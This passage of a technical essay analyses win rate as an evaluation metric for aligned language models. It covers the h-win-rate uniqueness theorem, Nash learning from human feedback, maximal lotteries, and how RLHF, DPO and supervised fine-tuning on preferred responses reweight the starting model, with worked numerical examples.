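where the model's score can be any number that compares two responses to the same prompt. For Li, *A* is a property of the model in relation to that distribution of pairs, and the accuracy on a finite benchmark is an estimate of it. If a model ranks 720 of 1,000 independent pairs correctly, the estimate is 0.72, and a standard bound puts the true value between 0.677 and 0.763 with at least 95% confidence. An error of at most 0.05 at the same confidence takes 738 pairs. Li also proposes recording the size of the difference between the two scores, which keeps information about how strongly the model favours a response but is more sensitive to response length and rare words.

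In a first experiment, Li took pairs of responses from the RewardBench benchmark and scored each response by the average log-probability that Qwen2.5 models gave its tokens (words or parts of words). Agreement rose with model size and instruction tuning, and varied between subsets of the benchmark. This suggests that *A* measures something real about a model, although the experiment covered only one family of models and one benchmark.

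The proposal and the theorem don't conflict. Li's quantity is linear in the distribution of pairs, since combining two benchmarks averages their results, but it isn't linear in the model. It measures how a model orders responses that someone else supplied. Li says it is not meant as a complete measure of human preference or alignment, and the statistical bound does not protect against noisy labels or an unsuitable set of pairs. A developer has good reason to use it to test whether a model can recognise a better answer, but it is at most indirect evidence of the quality of the answers the model writes.

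The quality of the indirect evidence depends on the models. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating* (2025) reports a strong correlation between how well language models write responses and how well they judge them, using a strong language model as the authority on preferences. It therefore proposes a benchmark that never scores a model's own responses. A correlation across existing models may well be enough for a rough ranking, but it might not hold for a model trained specifically to be a good judge. Checking for that would require computing a win rate from comparisons of the model's own responses.

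### Whether the conditions contain the conclusion

The proof is so short that the theorem seems to assume most of what it proves. Preference-consistency fixes the score of each response against every other, prevalence-consistency requires averaging those scores, and the average of a function of preference probabilities is an *h*-win rate by definition. Nobody appears to have published this objection or any other direct criticism of the theorem.

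The natural reply is that the conditions define what it means for a score to respect the data. Preferences determine which response is better, and sampling frequencies determine how much each response counts. The premises of any theorem of this kind contain its conclusion, but it can still be useful to learn that two plausible requirements leave only win rate. Someone who prefers another score has to explain which requirement to drop.

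This reply works better for preference-consistency than for prevalence-consistency. It would be odd to use human preferences to score models and then give a lower score to the response that people prefer. But a score can respect frequencies in several ways. Averaging the weaker of two draws uses the same frequencies as the win rate, and in the earlier table the resulting score rises whenever the model produces *a* more often. It fails prevalence-consistency only because a response's contribution isn't proportional to its frequency. Zhang and Ranganath write in their lay summary that win rate is "the only evaluation metric that respects the properties of the preference data being collected". That is true only if respecting the data includes proportionality.

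The argument for proportionality is good when a model's conversations are separate. If each user receives one response, and a bad response to one user doesn't make a bad response to another any worse, then each conversation should count equally and the overall score should be an average. The argument fails when the importance of one response depends on the others, as it does for the daily poem, or for an operator who would have to withdraw the product after one disastrous answer.

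In decision theory, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that a person whose choices between lotteries satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximising average utility. They derived the averaging from a ranking of lotteries instead of assuming it. Under the crucial axiom, independence, a person who prefers one lottery to another still prefers it after mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportion. A model that answers at random is a lottery over responses, so one could try to derive the win-rate theorem from a ranking of models that satisfies independence. The conclusion would then be less obviously built into the premises, although anyone who values variety or fears the worst case would reject independence for the same reasons that they reject linearity.

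Starting from rankings would also let the theorem allow Elo differences. Strictly speaking, it excludes them now because they aren't linear in the model's outputs. Elo ratings, which are used in chess, turn a win rate *w* into a difference of 400 × log₁₀( *w* / (1 − *w*) ) points, so a model with a win rate of 0.668 is about 121 points ahead of its opponent. This difference always ranks models in the same order as their win rates against the same opponent on the same prompts, so a developer who only wants to pick the best model can use either. The theorem's claim that only win rate is left is therefore best understood as allowing any increasing function of the final win rate.

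### One function for every prompt

Definition 3.2 applies the same function *h* to every prompt, which determines how a gain on one prompt trades off against a loss on another.

Suppose half of the prompts ask for recipes and half ask about drug doses, and two models face the same opponent. Model A has a preference probability of 0.9 on recipes and 0.5 on doses. Model B has 0.6 on recipes and 0.7 on doses. If *h* leaves the probabilities unchanged, A scores 0.70 and B scores 0.65. If *h* instead triples the probabilities for doses and leaves those for recipes unchanged, A scores (0.9 + 1.5) / 2 = 1.20 and B scores (0.6 + 2.1) / 2 = 1.35, so B ranks above A.

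The modified score still respects people's choices on every prompt, because both versions of *h* are strictly increasing. It's also linear in prompts, in model outputs and in opponent outputs. It fails Definition 3.2 only because a preference probability of 0.7 on a dose question earns more than a preference probability of 0.7 on a recipe. With a weaker form of preference-consistency that applied to each prompt separately, the same proof would go through, and the result would be

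score = Σ prompts(*x*) × model(*y*) × opponent(*y′*) × *hₓ*( P(*y* over *y′* given *x*) ),

with a possibly different function *hₓ* for each prompt. This family is much larger than the *h*-win rates. For any two models where each is better on some prompts, it includes scores that favour either one.

Comparison data can't determine which member of the family is right. Each label compares two responses to the same prompt, so the data don't show whether a better recipe matters as much as a better answer about a dose. For the same reason, Bradley–Terry scores have a separate arbitrary constant for each prompt. Using a single *h* assumes that equally strong preferences count equally on every prompt. That may be a reasonable default when nothing else is known, but people care more about some prompts than others.

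A developer who accepts the assumption can still give more weight to doses by changing the mix of prompts. Tripling the weight of dose questions has the same effect as making them three quarters of the prompts, which gives A a score of 0.600 and B a score of 0.675, in the same proportion as before. The developer then keeps a single *h* and expresses the judgement about importance through the choice of prompts. This works only when the functions for different prompts are multiples of one another, apart from added constants. If a small edge is valuable on recipes, but anything less than near-unanimous preference is worth little on doses, the functions have different shapes, and no mix of prompts can reproduce the score with a single *h*.

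## The choice of transformation and opponent

The theorem leaves the evaluator to choose the function *h* and the opponent distribution. Comparison data give the preference probabilities, but they do not determine how much more a probability of 0.99 is worth than one of 0.65, or which opponent a model should face.

The choice of transformation or opponent can determine which response scores higher. Suppose the opponent produces two responses, X and Y, equally often. People prefer response P to X with probability 0.99 and to Y with probability 0.30. They prefer response Q to each with probability 0.65.

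| Function *h* | Score of P | Score of Q | Share of X above which P scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural logarithm | −0.607 | −0.431 | 64.8% |
| None (plain win rate) | 0.645 | 0.650 | 50.7% |
| Logit | 1.874 | 0.619 | 26.9% |

Q has a slightly higher plain win rate, but P has a much higher average logit, because the logit of a near-certain win is very large. The logarithm adds little for a near-certain win and penalises heavy losses. In the last column, the opponent produces X 51% of the time instead of 50%, which raises P's plain win rate to 0.652, above Q's.

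The logit is also hard to estimate near 0 and 1. Raising a preference probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.31 to the logit, slightly more than raising it from 0.5 to 0.9, but a developer with a hundred comparisons could hardly tell 0.99 from 0.999. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) write that Azar and colleagues considered RLHF and DPO prone to overfitting, and that they left the probabilities untransformed in their own method, IPO, to avoid this.

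*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that the choice of common opponent also heavily affects rankings of real language models. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were evenly matched, yet GPT-4 Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time and GPT-4o beat it only 68%. The discrepancy is small, and GPT-4 Turbo was judging its own responses. The paper finds that such inconsistencies are larger between models of similar quality, which are also the models it is most important for a ranking to distinguish.

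### The shared optimum under Bradley–Terry

The ranking of P and Q can reverse because P does better against X and Q does better against Y. The Bradley–Terry model rules this out, since a response with a higher score has a higher preference probability against every opposing response. Proposition 4.1 in Zhang and Ranganath states that if the Bradley–Terry model holds with finite scores, and training can reach the best possible model, then every strictly increasing *h* and every opponent distribution lead to the same optimum. For each prompt, the optimal model produces only the response with the highest score, or any mixture of the responses that tie for it.

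The proof compares responses against one opposing response at a time. Because *h* is strictly increasing, the top-scoring response still does best against each opposing response after the transformation, so it also does best on average against any mixture of them. A model's *h*-win rate is an average over its own responses, so it cannot exceed the *h*-win rate of the top-scoring response.

In the three-response example, *a* has the highest average preference probability against the starting model and the highest average logit (2.140, compared with −0.058 for *b* and −0.463 for *c*). It also does best against an opponent that always produces *c*, so the model that always produces *a* is optimal in all three cases.

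The argument would work equally well if the Bradley–Terry model were replaced by one in which preference probabilities are some other increasing function of the difference in scores. However, it requires training without a penalty. With a KL penalty, the optimum generally depends on *h* again, even if the scores fit perfectly.

### Models short of the optimum

Developers usually have to choose between imperfect models, and *h* can matter in that choice even when Bradley–Terry holds exactly. Suppose the opponent's responses always score 0. One model's responses score 4 half the time and −2 the other half. A second model's responses always score 0.5.

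The first model has a win rate of (0.982 + 0.119) / 2 ≈ 0.551, and the second has a win rate of 0.622. Their mean scores are 1.0 and 0.5, which are also their average logits because the opponent's score is 0, so averaging logits reverses the order. The steadier model has the higher plain win rate because the logistic function flattens at high scores. Going from 0.5 to 4 adds 0.36 to the preference probability, while going from 0.5 to −2 subtracts 0.50.

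A stronger opponent reverses the order by win rate. If the opponent's response has a score of 4, the first model wins half of the comparisons in which it gives its good response, so its win rate is 0.251, compared with 0.029 for the second model. The average logits fall to −3.0 and −3.5, but the gap between them stays at 0.5. Under Bradley–Terry, the average logit is always the model's mean score minus the opponent's, so changing the opponent never changes the order by average logit. This is a practical advantage of the logit, which RLHF uses, but it disappears when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong.

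*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* warns that maximising scores can conflict with maximising the chance of winning even when preferences fit Bradley–Terry perfectly. This is compatible with Proposition 4.1, which assumes that the best possible model is available. If only the two models in this example were available, mean score and win rate would select different ones.

### Optimising the opponent

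A developer with no good reason to choose a particular opponent could look for a model that holds its own against all of them. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* formulates this as a game between two models, with the objective

max over models, min over opponents, of the model's win rate against the opponent.

The developer first trains a preference model, which takes two responses to a prompt and estimates the probability that one is preferred to the other, without assuming Bradley–Terry scores. The developer then uses training to search for a Nash equilibrium of the game, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing only its own. Because the game is symmetric, a model at equilibrium has a win rate of at least 0.5 against every opponent.

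If one response beats every other by a majority, the equilibrium model always produces it. Xing's example has three responses, *u*, *v* and *w*. Against an opponent that produces each a third of the time, the best model always produces *v*. But an opponent that always produces *u* beats that model with probability 0.599. No response beats *u* more than half the time, so the equilibrium model always produces *u*.

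When majorities form a cycle, the equilibrium is a mixture of responses. In Condorcet's example, people prefer *d* to *e*, *e* to *f*, and *f* to *d*, each with probability 2/3. A model that always gives the same response loses two thirds of the time to an opponent that always gives the response people prefer to it. Giving each response a third of the time yields a win rate of 0.5 against any opponent.

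The paper argues that such mixtures reflect the diversity of people's preferences better than RLHF does. Its example has three types of people, each of whom cares about only one pair of responses, and their preferences form a cycle. If the types make up 31.3%, 34.3% and 34.3% of the population, one response has a slightly higher reward than the others, and RLHF without a penalty produces only that one. The equilibrium produces the three responses 34.3%, 34.3% and 31.3% of the time. If the first type grows to slightly more than a third of the population, RLHF switches entirely to another response, while the equilibrium hardly changes.

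This stability doesn't extend to simple disagreements. If 51% of people prefer one of two responses, the equilibrium model always produces that response, and if the figure drops to 49%, it always produces the other. A different payoff can't fully solve the problem, because Shi and colleagues prove that no payoff that is a smooth function of the preference probabilities can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches a chosen target distribution, even if Bradley–Terry holds.

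In practice, developers add a KL penalty, which makes the equilibrium unique. The paper's algorithm, Nash-MD, improves the model at each step against a blend of the current model and the starting model. With exact preference probabilities and a penalty weight of τ, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the model after *T* steps is at most 8 / (τ²(*T* + 1)). This guarantee applies to a model that stores each response's probability in a table, and doesn't extend to neural networks. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses a simpler method, in which the model trains against itself, under more realistic assumptions about how a model stores its probabilities. It finds a possible instability and proposes a modified algorithm to reduce it.

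The original paper compared 14 models on a summarisation task, with Google's PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The RLHF model had a win rate of 99.0% against the starting model, and the best Nash-MD model had 98.2%. But the Nash-MD model won 59.8% of its direct comparisons with the RLHF model and beat all the other models. The starting model was so weak that win rates against it could barely separate the good models.

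Another model, trained only against the starting model, lost to every model except the starting model. Its win rate against the starting model was 94.3%, the lowest of the 13 trained models. Because the other trained models did better against the opponent it trained on, the choice of opponent can't fully explain its results, and poor optimisation probably played a part. The paper also says its experiments don't establish that one method is better than another, because RLHF used a different learned model from the other methods and nobody tuned the training settings carefully.

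### The effect of *h* in a game

Even with an optimised opponent, the transformation *h* must still be chosen. Zhang and Ranganath see no obvious reason to leave the probabilities untransformed, and point out that aligning a model to preferences need not be a zero-sum game. They give the logarithm as an alternative.

Shi and colleagues studied the choice for games in which the opponent minimises the model's *h*-win rate, assuming that no two responses are exactly tied. Every strictly increasing *h* leads the model to produce the majority winner when there is one. But if there is none, *h* affects which responses the model produces. A natural requirement is that it stay within the Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members all beat every response outside the group by a majority. For continuous functions that already select majority winners, this holds exactly when

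*h*(*p*) + *h*(1 − *p*) = 2*h*(0.5)

for every probability *p*. Untransformed probabilities and logits satisfy this equation, but logarithms do not.

An example with four responses shows how the transformation can change the result. Three of them form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability 0.9. The fourth loses to each of the three with probability 0.55. With untransformed probabilities or logits, the equilibrium model produces the three responses in the cycle equally often and never produces the fourth. With log probabilities, it always produces the fourth. The fourth response scores at least ln(0.45) ≈ −0.799 against any opponent, while an equal mixture of the other three averages −1.034 against any of the three.

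An operator who mainly wants to avoid heavy defeats might accept a response that loses to every alternative, although this choice looks perverse. That response never loses by much, whereas each of the others loses 90% of the time to one of its rivals.

### Maximal lotteries

A result from social choice theory, the study of rules for combining people's preferences into a collective decision, offers a reason to settle both choices at once. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over options whose expected majority margin against every other distribution is at least zero. The majority margin of *y* over *y′* is the share of people who prefer *y* minus the share who prefer *y′*, or 2 × P(*y* over *y′*) − 1. Because the margin only rescales the preference probability, a maximal lottery is also an equilibrium of Nash learning without a penalty. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025),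 in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, prove this for language models and show that it still holds when some people are indifferent, provided those people choose at random.

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, prove that this rule is the only one that satisfies two axioms:

- **Population-consistency:** if two separate groups of people would both choose the same lottery, the combined group must choose it too.
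- **Composition-consistency:** if everyone ranks certain options next to each other, those options are clones. Adding clones of one option must not change the probability of any option outside their group. Within the group, the rule must divide the probability in the same proportions as if the clones were the only options.

The theorem also requires technical conditions, such as continuity, and that ties be rare. Under the same conditions, only a rule that uses lotteries can satisfy both axioms.

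This is a rival uniqueness theorem for the same kind of data, and it fixes both *h* and the opponent. The opponent is whichever distribution would do best against the model, and the payoffs are the untransformed margins. Brandl and colleagues show that replacing each margin with its cube, which corresponds to the strictly increasing function *h*(*p*) = (2*p* − 1)³, gives a rule that satisfies composition-consistency but not population-consistency. Cubing the margins can also produce very different mixtures. If people prefer *d* to *e* with probability 0.6, *e* to *f* with 0.6, and *f* to *d* with 0.8, the maximal lottery gives *d*, *e* and *f* probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%. With cubed margins, these become about 3%, 93% and 3%.

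*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends the theorem to electorates with a finite number of voters. It also shows that the theorem requires infinitely many possible options. If the number of options is finite and at least five, some other rules satisfy both axioms and occasionally choose lotteries that are not maximal, although they stay approximately within the set of maximal lotteries. A language model with a cap on response length has a finite number of possible responses, so the uniqueness result doesn't strictly apply to it.

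### Which axioms conflict

The two theorems are compatible because they address different problems. Zhang and Ranganath score any given model against any given opponent, while Brandl and colleagues select a distribution directly from people's preferences. But choosing the model with the highest win rate against a fixed opponent also selects a distribution, so one can check whether that method satisfies the axioms.

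An example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues shows where it fails. Five people choose a favourite colour. Two rank red first, green second and blue last, and three rank blue first, red second and green last. Blue beats both other colours by three votes to two, so the maximal lottery always selects blue.

If green is not an option and the opponent answers red and blue equally often, always answering blue has a win rate of 0.55 and always answering red has 0.45. If the opponent then replaces half of its red answers with green, blue stays at 0.55, but red rises to 0.575 and overtakes blue, because everyone prefers red to green. Red and green are next to each other in all five rankings, so green is a clone of red, and composition-consistency requires that adding green not affect blue.

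Composition-consistency therefore conflicts with scoring against a fixed opponent under prevalence-consistency. Prevalence-consistency requires comparisons with green to count in proportion to how often the opponent produces green, while composition-consistency requires that the number of clones not affect the options outside their group. A developer who wants to know how a model performs against an existing product has good reason to count that product's responses as often as they occur. Composition-consistency is more attractive when the opponent is just a by-product of how someone collected the data, since near-duplicates could otherwise change the result for no good reason.

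Plain win rate has no such conflict with population-consistency. If a model has the highest win rate in each of two groups of people, it also has the highest win rate in the combined group, because the combined preference probabilities are averages of the two groups' probabilities. This can fail for other functions *h*, even with a fixed opponent. Suppose a second group of the same size has the preferences from the opening example with X and Y exchanged, so that it prefers P to X with probability 0.30 and to Y with probability 0.99. The average logit favours P in each group, by 1.874 to 0.619. In the combined population, people prefer P to each opposing response with probability 0.645, so the average logit favours Q, by 0.619 to 0.597. Plain win rate favours Q in both groups and in the combined population. Population-consistency therefore gives anyone who accepts it a reason to leave the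 probabilities untransformed, which the win-rate theorem doesn't.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the colour example on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, with 2,048 synthetic comparisons per dataset. The model trained with RLHF answered red almost every time, but answered blue when green was not an option. The model trained with a game-based method answered blue in both cases. When the preferences formed a cycle, the game-based model gave each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model settled on green. The results match the theory, but they come from a single prompt with one-word answers, so they provide little evidence about longer responses.

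They regard the choice of red as counterintuitive, since a majority ranks blue first. But all five people rank red first or second, and two rank blue last. The Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a person ranks it above another option, gives red 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Win rate against an opponent that produces all three colours equally often gives the same order. Someone who wants an answer that few people dislike could reasonably prefer red, but would have to give up composition-consistency to get it.

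## RLHF and supervised fine-tuning as reweightings of the starting model

The target of a training method is the distribution it would reach with unlimited data and a network able to represent any distribution. For both RLHF and supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses, the target is the starting model's distribution with each response's probability multiplied by a weight, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The weight rises with how much people like the response, and the two methods differ in how steeply it rises. Under both, a response that the starting model never gives keeps a probability of zero.

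### Why average reward is a form of win rate

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the logit of a preference probability is a difference in rewards. Averaging over the model's responses and the opponent's gives

logit win rate = model's average reward − opponent's average reward.

Training the model doesn't change the opponent's average reward, so any increase in the model's average reward raises its logit win rate by the same amount against any opponent. This is why RLHF can train without sampling responses from an opponent. The logit win rate is an *h*-win rate with the logit as *h*, which is why Zhang and Ranganath classify RLHF as direct win-rate optimisation.

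In the three-response example, the starting model has an average reward of 0.463, and a model that produces *a*, *b* and *c* with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has an average reward of 1.423. The second model's logit win rate against the first is the difference between these averages, 0.960.

The equation holds only if Bradley–Terry scores fit the preference data. Even then, RLHF optimises the logit win rate rather than the plain win rate, and imperfect models can rank differently under the two.

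### Correspondence and consistency

Zhang and Ranganath judge training objectives by two properties. An objective has win-rate correspondence if any improvement in it also improves *h*-win rate. It has win-rate consistency if its optimum attains the highest possible *h*-win rate. Correspondence lets a developer use the objective to tell whether the model is getting better during training. Without consistency, even perfect training would fall short of the highest possible *h*-win rate.

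An objective that is an *h*-win rate has both properties, but RLHF as developers use it lacks both because of the KL penalty. When β is 1, going from the model that always produces *a* back to the starting model raises the penalised objective from 0.300 to 0.463 but lowers the win rate from 0.872 to 0.5.

Weaker versions of the properties survive the penalty:

- **Regularised correspondence:** if the objective improves, then either the *h*-win rate has risen or the model has moved closer to the starting model.
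- **Regularised consistency:** the optimum has the highest *h*-win rate of any model that is no further from the starting model than the optimum is.

The objective is the *h*-win rate minus β times the distance from the starting model, so it can rise only if the *h*-win rate rises or the distance falls. The optimum also has the highest *h*-win rate of any model at the same distance or less, because a model with a higher one would score higher on the objective.

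Regularised correspondence gives developers much less assurance than the original property, because they can no longer tell from a rising objective which of the two quantities has improved. In practice, they can track the reward and the KL divergence separately.

### The RLHF target

Let *g*(*y*) be the average of *h*(P(*y* over *y′*)) over the opponent's responses. For one prompt, the penalised objective is

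Σ model(*y*) × *g*(*y*) − β × Σ model(*y*) × ln( model(*y*) / start(*y*) ).

Now define

target(*y*) = start(*y*) × exp( *g*(*y*) / β ) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the sum of the numerators over all responses, so that the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives *g*(*y*) = β × ln( target(*y*) / start(*y*) ) + β × ln *Z*. Substituting this into the objective cancels the starting probabilities and leaves

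objective = β × ln *Z* − β × KL(model, target).

The first term doesn't depend on the model. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the objective is highest when the model equals the target.

For RLHF, *g*(*y*) is the average logit preference. Under Bradley–Terry this is the reward of *y* minus a constant, and the constant cancels in the rescaling. The weight on each response is therefore its Bradley–Terry strength raised to the power 1/β. The strengths of *a*, *b* and *c* are 13.5, 1.5 and 1, so with β set to 1 the products are

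0.1 × 13.5 = 1.35, 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, 0.4 × 1 = 0.40.

They sum to 2.5, which gives a target of 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. Its win rate against the starting model is

0.54 × 0.872 + 0.30 × 0.500 + 0.16 × 0.407 ≈ 0.686.

With rewards of 2.603, 0.405 and 0, the target scores ln 2.5 ≈ 0.916 on the penalised objective. The model with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 scores 0.910. The difference of 0.006 is the model's KL divergence from the target.

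*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) states the same result in terms of odds. At the optimum, the odds between two responses equal the starting model's odds times the annotators' odds raised to the power 1/β. Suppose the starting model is five times as likely to produce *b* as *a*, and annotators prefer *a* by 9 to 1. If β is 1, the trained model produces *a* more often, by 9 to 5. If β is 2, the annotators' odds shrink to 3 to 1, so the trained model still produces *b* more often. The same is true for any β above about 1.37, even though the reward model ranks the two responses correctly.

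DPO has the same target when Bradley–Terry holds, although it trains on a different loss. Replacing the logit with another *h* changes the target and gives the same β a different effect. If *h* leaves probabilities unchanged, the target for β = 1 has a win rate of only 0.520, because average preference probabilities differ by much less than average logits.

### The fine-tuning target

Supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses has no β. Suppose that both responses in every pair come from the starting model, and write *q*(*y*) for the average preference probability of *y* against the starting model. A response can become the chosen one in two ways, by being drawn first and winning or by being drawn second and winning. Its probability among the chosen responses is therefore

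target(*y*) = 2 × start(*y*) × *q*(*y*).

Supervised fine-tuning minimises the average of −ln(model(*y*)) over the chosen responses. This average equals the KL divergence from the distribution of chosen responses to the model, plus a constant, so with enough data the model matches that distribution. The distribution is the starting model with each response's probability multiplied by twice its average probability of being preferred, so fine-tuning can at most double the probability of any response. In contrast, RLHF multiplies the probability of *a* by 5.4 when β is 1 and by 9.2 when β is 0.5.

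In the example, the fine-tuning target is

2 × 0.1 × 0.872 ≈ 0.174, 2 × 0.5 × 0.500 = 0.500, 2 × 0.4 × 0.407 ≈ 0.326.

| Target | Probabilities of *a*, *b* and *c* | KL from the starting model | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.100, 0.500, 0.400 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred responses | 0.174, 0.500, 0.326 | 0.030 | 0.535 |
| RLHF, β = 2 | 0.266, 0.444, 0.290 | 0.115 | 0.572 |
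| RLHF, β = 1 | 0.540, 0.300, 0.160 | 0.611 | 0.686 |
| RLHF, β = 0.5 | 0.923, 0.057, 0.020 | 1.866 | 0.842 |
| Always *a* | 1, 0, 0 | 2.303 | 0.872 |

Zhang and Ranganath do not count fine-tuning on preferred responses as win-rate optimisation, because it has neither correspondence nor consistency. The table contains a counterexample to correspondence. The RLHF target for β = 1 has a fine-tuning loss of 1.306 and a win rate of 0.686, while the fine-tuning target has a loss of 1.017 and a win rate of 0.535. Fine-tuning the RLHF model on chosen responses from the original data would therefore steadily lower the loss but also lower the win rate.

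### The gain from one round

Theorem 5.1 in Zhang and Ranganath gives the win rate of the fine-tuning target against the starting model exactly:

win rate = 0.5 + 2 × variance of *q*(*y*),

where the variance is over responses drawn from the starting model. With several prompts, it is the average of the variances within each prompt.

The proof takes a few lines. The win rate of any model against the starting model is the average of *q* over the model's responses. For the fine-tuning target this is

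Σ 2 × start(*y*) × *q*(*y*) × *q*(*y*) = 2 × average of *q*².

The average of *q*² is the variance of *q* plus the square of its average. That average is 0.5, the starting model's win rate against itself, so the right-hand side is 2 × (variance + 0.25), or 0.5 plus twice the variance.

In the example, *q* is 0.872 for *a*, 0.5 for *b* and 0.407 for *c*. The variance is

0.1 × 0.372² + 0.5 × 0² + 0.4 × 0.093² ≈ 0.0173,

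which gives a win rate of 0.535, as in the table. Most of the variance comes from *a*, and the gain is small because *a* is rare. If the starting model had produced *a*, *b* and *c* with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, one round of fine-tuning would have reached a win rate of 0.586 against that model.

The variance can't be negative, so exact fine-tuning never lowers the win rate against the starting model. It also can't raise the win rate when people like all of the model's responses equally. Zhang and Ranganath conclude that developers who plan to fine-tune should collect responses that differ more in how much people like them. Sampling more varied wording won't help if annotators are indifferent to it.

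### Why one round falls short

Zhang and Ranganath prove that the win rate after fine-tuning is below 1 whenever the starting model can give at least three responses to some prompt. The highest possible win rate can also be below 1, as it is in the example, so showing that fine-tuning misses it takes a further argument. Every response is sometimes compared with a copy of itself and wins half of those comparisons. Its average preference probability is therefore above zero, and the fine-tuning target still gives it some probability. To reach the highest win rate, a model would have to drop every response that isn't among the best. So one round of fine-tuning never reaches it if people like some of the starting model's responses more than others.

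A tighter limit follows from the formula 2 × average of *q*². Suppose a developer draws three responses from the starting model and asks a different annotator to judge each of the three pairs. The chance that a given response *y* wins both of its comparisons is *q*(*y*)², so the average of *q*² is the chance that the first of the three responses wins both. At most one of the three can win both, and by symmetry each has the same chance, so that chance is at most one third. One round of fine-tuning therefore can't raise the win rate above 2/3, whatever people's preferences are, even if they don't fit Bradley–Terry. RLHF exceeds this limit in the example with β = 1.

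### Best-of-two and best-of-*n*

Fine-tuning comes closest to the limit when annotators always agree and the starting model almost never repeats a response. In this case, a chosen response is the better of two draws from the starting model, so fine-tuning imitates best-of-two sampling. One of three random responses always beats the other two, so the win rate is exactly 2/3.

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, study best-of-*n* sampling, in which a system draws *n* responses from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest reward. They assume that the response with the higher reward always wins and that no two rewards are equal. The system's win rate against a single draw from the starting model is then *n* / (*n* + 1), because each of the *n* + 1 responses is equally likely to be the best, and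 the system loses only when the best one is the starting model's single draw. The win rate is 2/3 for *n* = 2 and 4/5 for *n* = 4.

Best-of-*n* also reweights the starting model. It gives each response a weight of *n* × *Q*ⁿ⁻¹, where *Q* is the share of the starting model's responses that the response beats. For *n* = 2 this is 2*Q*, which matches the fine-tuning weight 2*q* when preferences are deterministic. Theorem 5.1 extends the best-of-two result to annotators who disagree. Disagreement lowers the win rate. In the running example, always choosing the higher-scoring of two responses gives a win rate of 0.556, while the annotators' less consistent choices give 0.535.

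Gui and colleagues also compare best-of-*n* with the best possible tradeoff between win rate and KL divergence from the starting model. The weights that give the highest win rate at a given KL divergence are exp(*c* × *Q*) for some constant *c*, by the same derivation as for the RLHF target. At the KL divergence of best-of-two sampling, about 0.193, these weights give a win rate of 0.676, compared with 0.667 for best-of-two. The gap is even smaller for larger *n*. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) connects best-of-*n* to the RLHF target. Under strong assumptions, increasing *n* has approximately the same effect as lowering β.

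KL divergence is an imperfect measure of how much a model has changed. Gui and colleagues found large differences in response length between models, but the estimated KL divergences did not reflect these differences.

The disadvantage of best-of-*n* sampling is that every reply requires *n* samples. Fine-tuning on the selected responses would avoid this, since it trains the model to match the best-of-*n* distribution. But Gui and colleagues saw only marginal gains from this fine-tuning and proposed a method that also trains on the worst of the *n* responses.

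### Stricter filters

Keeping the winner of a pair is only one way to choose training data. Theorem 5.2 covers any filter. Let *F*(*y*) be the chance that the filter keeps a response *y* drawn from the starting model, averaged over the responses it might meet and the labels it might get. The target is then proportional to start(*y*) × *F*(*y*), and

win rate = 0.5 + covariance of *F* and *q* / average of *F*.

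The proof is the same as before, with one *q* replaced by *F*. When the filter keeps the winner of each pair, *F* equals *q*, the covariance becomes a variance, and the average of *F* is 0.5, so the formula reduces to Theorem 5.1. By this formula, filters do better when they keep few responses, provided people like the ones they keep.

| Filter | Share of sampled responses kept | Probability of *a* after training | Win rate |
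|---|---|---|---|
| Wins a comparison | 50% | 0.174 | 0.535 |
| Wins a comparison with a different response | 29% | 0.284 | 0.579 |
| Wins two separate comparisons | 27% | 0.285 | 0.583 |
| Has an average preference probability above 0.8 | 10% | 1 | 0.872 |

The second filter matters in practice because a developer would normally discard pairs of identical responses before having them labeled. In the example, discarding them more than doubles the gain, but only because identical pairs are so common there.

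The last filter reaches the maximum in a single round, so the lack of consistency comes from the usual rule for choosing training data, not from supervised fine-tuning itself. But this filter requires an estimate of each response's average preference probability, which takes many comparisons per response or a good reward model. It also discards nine tenths of the samples here, and would discard far more if the best response were rarer.

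### Repeated rounds

A developer can also apply the ordinary filter repeatedly. In each round, the latest model writes new pairs, annotators label them, and the developer fine-tunes on the winners. In the example, this gives the following win rates against the original starting model.

| Rounds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 0.535 | 0.586 | 0.658 | 0.741 | 0.813 | 0.854 |

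The gains grow at first because *a* becomes more common and so appears in more pairs. Further rounds approach the maximum of 0.872. Each round needs new responses and labels, because more training on the first set of pairs would only bring the model closer to the first target. With deterministic preferences and no repeated responses, each round doubles the *n* in best-of-*n* sampling, so two rounds match best-of-four and three match best-of-eight.

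*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses repeated training on outputs that users have chosen. Image generators such as Midjourney, for example, offer four pictures for each prompt, and users' favourites end up in datasets that train later models. Ferbach and colleagues assume that users choose among *K* outputs with probabilities proportional to the outputs' Bradley–Terry strengths. For *K* = 2, each round is exactly fine-tuning on preferred responses. They prove that, if rewards have an upper limit, repeated rounds concentrate the model on the highest-reward outputs that the starting model can produce.

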